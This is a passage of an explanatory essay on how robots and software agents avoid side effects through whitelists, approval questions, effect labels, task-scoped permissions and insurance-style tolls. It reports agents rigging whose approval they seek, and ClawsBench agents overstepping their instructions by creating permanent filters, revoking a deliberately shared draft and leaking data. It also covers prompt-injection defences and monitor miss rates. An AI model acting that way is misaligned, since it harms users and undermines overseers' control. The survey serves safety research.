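Separate features for each object do help in the factory that reuses its clay. The user can lock the good vases and free the misshapen ones. A list of kinds allows this only if "misshapen vase" is itself a kind. But each vase then needs its own feature, so with 500 vases the robot may have 500 things to ask about, unless it can assume that the same answer applies to all vases of one sort.

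Clinginess returns in a stricter form. The robot must avoid any state in which a locked feature differs from its initial value, no matter who changed it. If a child might drop a glass while the robot works, the robot has no permitted plan unless it can rule out the accident. It must lock the glasses away whatever the drawbacks, whereas a penalty would let it weigh them. If the cupboard's lock is itself an unknown feature, the robot has to ask before using it, which at least alerts the family. Zhang and colleagues did not meet this problem in their tests because, as they say in 2020, they assume that features stay the same unless the robot changes them.

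### What must a person know to answer?

Suppose the robot asks a worker, "May I put the vase on the belt?" To answer well, she has to know where the belt leads, whether it is running and whether anybody is waiting at the end. If she started work that morning, the robot may have more information about the belt than she does. A robot with a good model should include its prediction in the question by asking whether it may send the vase to be crushed, so that she only needs to know whether she wants to keep the vase.

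In the box example, the robot lacks knowledge that the user has. She refuses to let it move a box because she knows the box is full of glasses. Her refusal lets the robot behave correctly without learning what moving the box would cause. Questions can therefore fill gaps in the robot's causal knowledge, but only about things that already have their own feature.

*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when software agents should ask before acting, has one response for an action that needs the user's approval and another for a missing fact, because an agent that confuses them needs a different correction in each case. A request to use the belt can involve both. If the robot doesn't know where the belt leads, it should find out before asking for approval, perhaps from somebody other than the vase's owner.

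*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) sets the standard that, before an agent may act on an instruction, it must settle every claim behind the instruction from what it has observed, resolve it with the user's answer, or disclose it while the action can still be undone. Under this standard, a robot could put the vase on the belt and say at once that the belt leads to a crusher, provided somebody can still get the vase off before step 4. If nobody is near enough, the robot has to look or ask first.

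In practice, the questions put to people often contain the judgement they should be making. An experiment on permission rules, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), asked people whether an assistant that was tidying up should delete, on its own, an item that is "clearly junk or an obvious duplicate". Most people can answer that easily, but the question assumes that the assistant has correctly decided whether a particular file is junk, which is the hard part.

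Asking about each action separately did not solve the problem either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 113 participants who supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Deciding action by action blocked more overreach than rules written in advance, but people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood what agents did mainly from what they could see and review, and were less sure about the rest. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and advise against treating them as stable preferences. An agent treats them that way if it adds a permanent whitelist entry each time someone says yes. The worker who agrees to one vase on one belt on Monday has not agreed to every vase on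 every belt, so to store her answer safely, the robot has to record the conditions under which she gave it. It may not know which of those conditions mattered to her.

### Reasons to influence the answer

An agent that earns more reward when people allow a change has a reason to seek their permission. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child decides the outcome by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable.

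A factory robot with two supervisors is in the child's position. If one of them approves everything and clearing the bench earns 10 points, the robot scores highest by asking only that supervisor, and it can do so without lying to anyone.

Checking how often people say yes would not catch every case, because a robot could influence which requests people approve without changing the share they approve. In a similar example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. It always does this, because losing on purpose is easier than winning, but each colour still has an even chance of being the one the agent wants to win.

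Turner proposed that the agent should be indifferent to whether people approve an extension of the list. This is hard to arrange without distorting the agent's incentive to ask. An indifferent agent expects the same reward after a yes as after a no. If that reward is no more than it would get by staying silent, it has no reason to ask, and if the reward is higher, it gains by asking pointless questions. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the user's preferences are fixed and that she reports them correctly, so the agent can choose what to ask about but cannot affect her answers.

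Even if the agent never manipulates anyone, looking for valuable permissions will lead it to collect mistaken ones. Suppose a user wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests. A robot that asks permission for ten harmful shortcuts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one approved, and its planner will use that shortcut if doing so increases its reward. Turner expected mistakes even with extreme care, and wanted the agent to notice when an approved outcome might not be what people had wanted, and to check again.

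### Learning from people's reactions

Zhang's robot knows every feature and is missing only the user's opinion of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues study agents that have no prior knowledge of their side effects. The agent collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and then plans again. The designer sets how much task performance the agent may give up to reduce the harm.

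In one simulation, an agent pushes a box across a 15-by-15 grid and dirties a rug if the box goes over it. The agent received several kinds of simulated human feedback. When the person approved or rejected randomly chosen actions, about 500 answers greatly reduced the damage. Corrections, in which the person watches and steps in, were also efficient but require constant attention. Demonstrations did not always work, even in large numbers, partly because they contain too few examples of what to avoid.

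Saisubramanian and colleagues then removed the type of floor from the agent's description of the world, and the agent learned less well. The person rejects pushing the box on the rug and accepts it elsewhere, but the agent can't tell the two apart, so the answers look contradictory. The two belts would produce the same conflict. Contradictory answers are a sign that the agent's description lacks something, whereas a missing condition on a whitelist entry gives no such sign. However, the contradiction appears only if people have judged the same action in both places.

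This method covers only side effects that are visible immediately after an action, so delayed harm is outside its scope. At step 1 the vase is whole, so a person who doesn't know about the crusher approves. At step 4 the vase breaks while the robot is standing still, and rejecting that step teaches the robot that standing still is harmful. Saisubramanian and colleagues also note that people may find it hard to judge actions in isolation.

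*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) deals with this by grading whole runs, for example as harmless, mild, moderate or severe. A run that ends in the crusher gets a bad grade even if each step seemed harmless. Someone has to see how each run ends, and the agent has to work out from many graded runs which early actions lead to bad endings. If those runs take place in the real factory, the agent will break real vases before it learns to avoid the crusher.

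*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) tries to make better use of people's time by letting the agent choose both where to ask and what form of feedback to ask for. The agent groups similar states, asks more often in groups where its predictions have been wrong, and picks the form of feedback by weighing what it expects to learn against the effort for the person. In one of the four simulated settings, the robot cannot avoid breaking some vases, but breaking one on a carpet counts as mild damage and breaking one on a hard floor counts as severe. The method caused no more damage than the alternatives, but it made the robot slower. The average task cost was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored the vases and 54 for one that knew the true penalties from the start.

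Both studies used simulated people. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback the agent receives is immediate and accurate, and they too count only immediate effects. Their results show how efficiently an agent can learn from good answers, but not whether people would give such answers about a conveyor belt.

A person can also help by changing the agent's surroundings instead of judging its actions. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this method, called environment shaping. The agent shows the person a few sample runs, and the person then makes a change such as moving a vase to a corner or covering the rug with a protective sheet. In the box-pushing simulation, the helper needed at most five sample runs to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the agent's route. The method also works for harm that depends on a whole run, so it could help in the belt example, where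 the owner could fit a barrier that stops vases before they reach the crusher. She would have to recognise from the sample runs where the vases will end up, and be allowed to alter the machine.

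## Do the permission lists of today's software agents face the same problem?

Many software agents are language models that act by calling tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "delete file". Designers often restrict them with permission lists. The program around the model checks each call against the list and runs or blocks it. A whitelist penalty doesn't block anything; it penalises the agent for unlisted changes in the world. A permission list needs no $\beta$ or object detector, because a tool call is a line of text that a program can check exactly.

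Both kinds of list still use a short description as a proxy for the consequences. Suppose a coding agent has permission to push, or upload its changes to a shared code repository. On a scratch branch, a separate copy of the code for experiments, a push is harmless. On a branch that the company deploys automatically, the same command releases the change to every customer a few minutes later. A list that contains only "push" permits both, just as the whitelist entry for putting a vase on a belt doesn't distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones.

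Designers of real products handle this case by adding conditions to their rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent whose default permission rules block pushes directly to the main branch but allow pushes to the branch the agent is working on. These rules depend on the branch's name, so they work only where the name is a reliable sign of what will happen after the push.

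### Harm through permitted commands

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as office assistants on simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, and Google Calendar, Docs and Drive. Each run was scored by comparing the databases before and after, so the scores depended on the changes an agent made, not the calls it used. Of the 44 tasks, 24 tested safety, for example by giving the agent a chance to send confidential figures to an outsider.

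All six models ran inside OpenClaw, a program that limited them to six shell commands unless somebody approved an exception. Given full instructions for the services and a set of safety rules, the models completed 39% to 63% of ordinary tasks and did something harmful in 7% to 23% of safety trials. Across OpenClaw and three other programs for running agents, the harmful share ranged from 7% to 33%. A list of allowed commands could hardly have prevented this, since an agent that handles email needs the same command to send a harmless message as to leak information.

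Some agents did more than the user had asked. One model was asked to clean up an inbox once and created at least 23 permanent filters. Another was asked to lock down sensitive files and also removed public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose. A third removed a protected user from an engineering channel without checking whether that person was on leave.

Li and colleagues designed the safety tasks to provoke violations, so the rates in everyday work could differ. The models also date from early 2026. Without the instructions and safety rules, the same models caused harm in at most 4% of safety trials, but they also completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks. Like the kitchen robot that lacks an entry for eggs, they were safe because they did little.

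### Declaring what each tool does

The designer could instead attach a statement of its effect to every tool. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office and online shop, called EffectWorld, in which each tool declares one of four effects:

| Effect | What the tool does | Examples | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the answer is already known |
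| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Find events, list emails | Don't repeat it unless a write came in between |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event, add an item to the cart | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email, place an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

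Kovalenko and Redchych classify an action as a write or as destructive by its consequences, whatever its mechanism. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but they count it as destructive because the recipients have read it. A whitelist of changes from one kind of object to another would miss this, since a mailbox with one more message is still a mailbox.

Each tool's definition also states which records it reads and writes, and whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once. For example, cancelling an order a second time does no further harm, but sending an email again delivers a duplicate. With this information, a checking program can replay an agent's calls on a fresh copy of the starting state and judge the result without a person or language model. A run is "effect-safe" if the user confirmed every destructive call, the agent read each record before changing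 it, and it never repeated a write that adds something new each time. To count as a success, the run must also reach the goal and change nothing outside it.

The two researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, on examples of good runs in the office. Its success rate rose in all three tests:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks of the kinds it trained on | 53% | 99% |
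| Office tasks with new kinds of request and irrelevant extra tools | 52% | 81% |
| Online shop, with tools it had never seen | 74% | 83% |

Care with irreversible actions carried over less well from the office tasks to the shop. Before training, the model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 familiar office tasks, and training removed almost all violations there. In the shop, unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks after training. When a user asked to buy something, the trained versions of the model paid without asking for confirmation in about half or more of the 28 tasks. If the user then complained about the wording of the answer, the model could pay again.

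A likely reason is that the model's training showed it each tool's name, description and inputs but not the effect labels, so it learned to ask for confirmation before "delete event" but not before irreversible actions in general. Kovalenko and Redchych tried writing the labels into the descriptions and renaming the office tools in a third of their office examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, and the share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%.

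Three other small models showed the same pattern, each making one or two unconfirmed calls in the shop before training and 45, 6 and 39 respectively afterwards. None of the models had more than four billion parameters, so larger ones may generalise better. The simulated user also approved every proposal it recognised, including mistaken ones, so confirmation was a weaker safeguard than it would be with an attentive person.

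People wrote EffectWorld's declarations by hand, using causal knowledge such as that a recipient will read an email and that placing an order moves money. This took little work, with one effect, one flag and one pattern of records per tool, because each tool has the same effect in all circumstances. The method can go wrong when a tool's effect depends on the circumstances. In EffectWorld's shop, changing a delivery address counts as a write because someone can correct it later. In a real shop that is true only until the parcel leaves, after which the same call belongs in the destructive row.

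### How informative are the labels on real tools?

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. It lets a tool's publisher state, in four yes-or-no labels, whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive, which is the same caution a whitelist applies to an unlisted change.

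These labels are only hints. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and that programs vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. It recommends leaving guarantees to other controls, such as sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. A label on one tool also can't express a risk that depends on the agent's other tools. The project gives the example of searching someone's emails, which is neither safe nor dangerous in itself.

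Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry, without calling any of the tools. About 74% had at least one label, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in every field. Among other publishers' tools, 53% had at least one label. The label for destructive changes appeared on 66% of all tools, mostly on tools that only read, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% had this label where it applied, and 3.1% were labelled as destructive.

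Complete labels would still leave out most of what an agent needs. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that plans a trip on a €1,500 budget and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking call works as intended, but together the bookings exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight that the airline won't refund.

They list eight such failures and conclude that the four labels cannot fully express what a program would need to rule out any of them. One is a delayed effect much like the vase on the belt. An agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier acts on it, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal succeeds but does not undo what the supplier has already done. To predict that, the agent needs information about the supplier that no description of the "send offer" tool contains.

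A wrong whitelist entry can be worse than a missing one. *Atomix* (2026) presents a system that controls the effects of an agent's tool calls using human-written descriptions of each tool. With correct descriptions, no unwanted irreversible effects got through in 200 trials. Seventeen got through when the descriptions gave the wrong class of effect, and 35 when they left out the instructions for undoing an action. None got through when the descriptions listed too wide a range of affected resources. Listing too wide a range resembles leaving an entry off a whitelist, while giving the wrong class of effect resembles writing an entry that lacks a condition.

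### Permissions for one task at a time

If the right permissions depend on the task, the designer can give the agent a new list for each one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for language-model agents. In the paper's example, sending an email is legitimate when the user has asked the agent to update Alice, but may leak private information when the user has asked only for a summary of unread messages. A single fixed policy would block too little if it were loose enough for every task, and would block actions that other tasks need if it were written for just one.

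In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and writes rules that name the permitted tools and limit their inputs. The system blocks any call that matches no rule. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. The task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent then needs permission to read emails and post messages. After the agent looks up the user's account name, the rules narrow to allow posts only to that account.

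A separate program checks every proposed change to the rules by logic alone. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. The new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Any other change needs approval. In one set of tests only 6% of changes did, so a person would have had few requests to review.

Shi and colleagues tested how well Progent resists instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. These results assume a careless user who approves every request for more permissions. When people reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

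Progent can block an attack that requires a call the task doesn't need, as attacks usually do. But side effects often come from calls that the task does need, and Shi and colleagues say that their system cannot stop harm that stays within the permissions necessary for the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

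Progent therefore supplies the task-specific part of what Krakovna asked for, but only some of the causal part. In the push example, a policy could allow pushes only to the scratch branch. If a colleague connected that branch to the live website last night, the model that writes the policy could not learn this from the user's request or the text of the command. It would have to inspect the deployment settings first.

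Later work varies how an agent gets its permissions. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) use a language model to draft short-lived permissions from several sources, such as the user's request and the tools' instructions. A rule-based checker validates these permissions before any side effect takes place. In their tests, the system blocked the violations without rejecting harmless actions.

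*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) is closer to Turner's penalty, because its training discourages the agent from exceeding a predefined limit on the authority each task requires. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 64% to 98%, and uses of excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The paper recommends this training as an extra layer alongside permission checks and sandboxes. Like a whitelist, the training depends on someone setting the right limit for each task.

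Better information about permissions can help agents refuse unauthorised requests without helping them complete authorised ones. *SudoBench* (2026) tested models on both. Labels showing where information came from and checks on the scope of a permission raised the refusal rate for unauthorised requests from 40% to 86%, while the completion rate for authorised requests stayed between 61% and 63%. Four models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones.

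Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed lists with a judgement about the task. The agent can read files and edit the current project without a further check. For riskier actions, a second language model compares the agent's call with a list of blocked actions, a list of exceptions and what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, this model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

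In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since made the mode the default on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a significantly higher miss rate on tasks that were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised.

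### Comparing a tool call with doing nothing

A permission system also has to define what counts as an effect. *TraceGrant* (2026), a security framework for agents, defines a task effect as a change outside the agent, caused by a tool call, that is observable, lasting or of practical consequence. It does not specify what the world should be compared with to identify a change. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a definition much closer to an impact measure, as part of a scheme for insuring agents one action at a time.

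A contract first names the outside systems that matter, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to other people and live websites. Let $s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1}$ be the condition of those systems one step after the agent acts. Action $a$ has a side effect if

$$P\big(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1} \mid do(a)\big) \neq P\big(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1} \mid do(\varnothing)\big)$$

for at least one named system, where $\varnothing$ is the no-op, and if the agent cannot reverse the change by itself within the time and cost that the contract allows. An email to a customer meets both conditions. A draft that the agent can delete at once does not.

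To set the price of an action, Chen replaces the no-op with a safe default, which serves the same purpose but commits the user to as little as possible. For "send email" it is "save draft", and for deleting a database table it is recording the proposed deletion without carrying it out. The contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the agent's operator can't pick a convenient one later. The charge is

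$$\text{toll}(a) = \rho(L_a) - \rho(L_{a^0}),$$

where $L_a$ is the total loss by the end of the period if the agent takes action $a$, $L_{a^0}$ is the loss if it takes the safe default, and $\rho$ turns an uncertain loss into a single figure. Both futures assume that the agent then follows the same fixed plan, whereas an inaction rollout assumes that it stops.

Suppose a push to the deploying branch has a 2% chance of breaking a website, which would cost €5,000, and the safe default, submitting the change for review, carries no risk. If $\rho$ is the average, the toll is €100. An agent with a budget of €250 can make two such pushes, but must submit the third change for review or ask a person. In practice, the system would use a cautious upper estimate of each toll, because computing the exact figure for every action would take too long.

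Chen also proves that, under certain conditions, dividing an action into smaller ones does not reduce the total charge. If $E$ is the exposure so far and $\Phi$ gives the total charge for any level of exposure, an action that adds $\Delta E$ is charged $\Phi(E + \Delta E) - \Phi(E)$. The intermediate terms cancel over a series of actions, so ten payments of €100 incur the same total charge as one of €1,000. Turner's discount for noise lacked this property, which is why a robot could wear down a vase with almost no penalty.

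The toll includes delayed harm, because it counts losses up to the end of the period. But an action incurs a toll only if it changes something on the list at the next step. If the contract lists the live website but not the code repository, a push to the repository changes nothing on the list at the next step, so the agent incurs no toll when the website breaks ten minutes later. The designer can close this gap by listing the repository too, but has to know that changes to it affect the website. Estimating the losses requires similar knowledge, which Chen expects to come from a simulator, a causal model or records of past actions.
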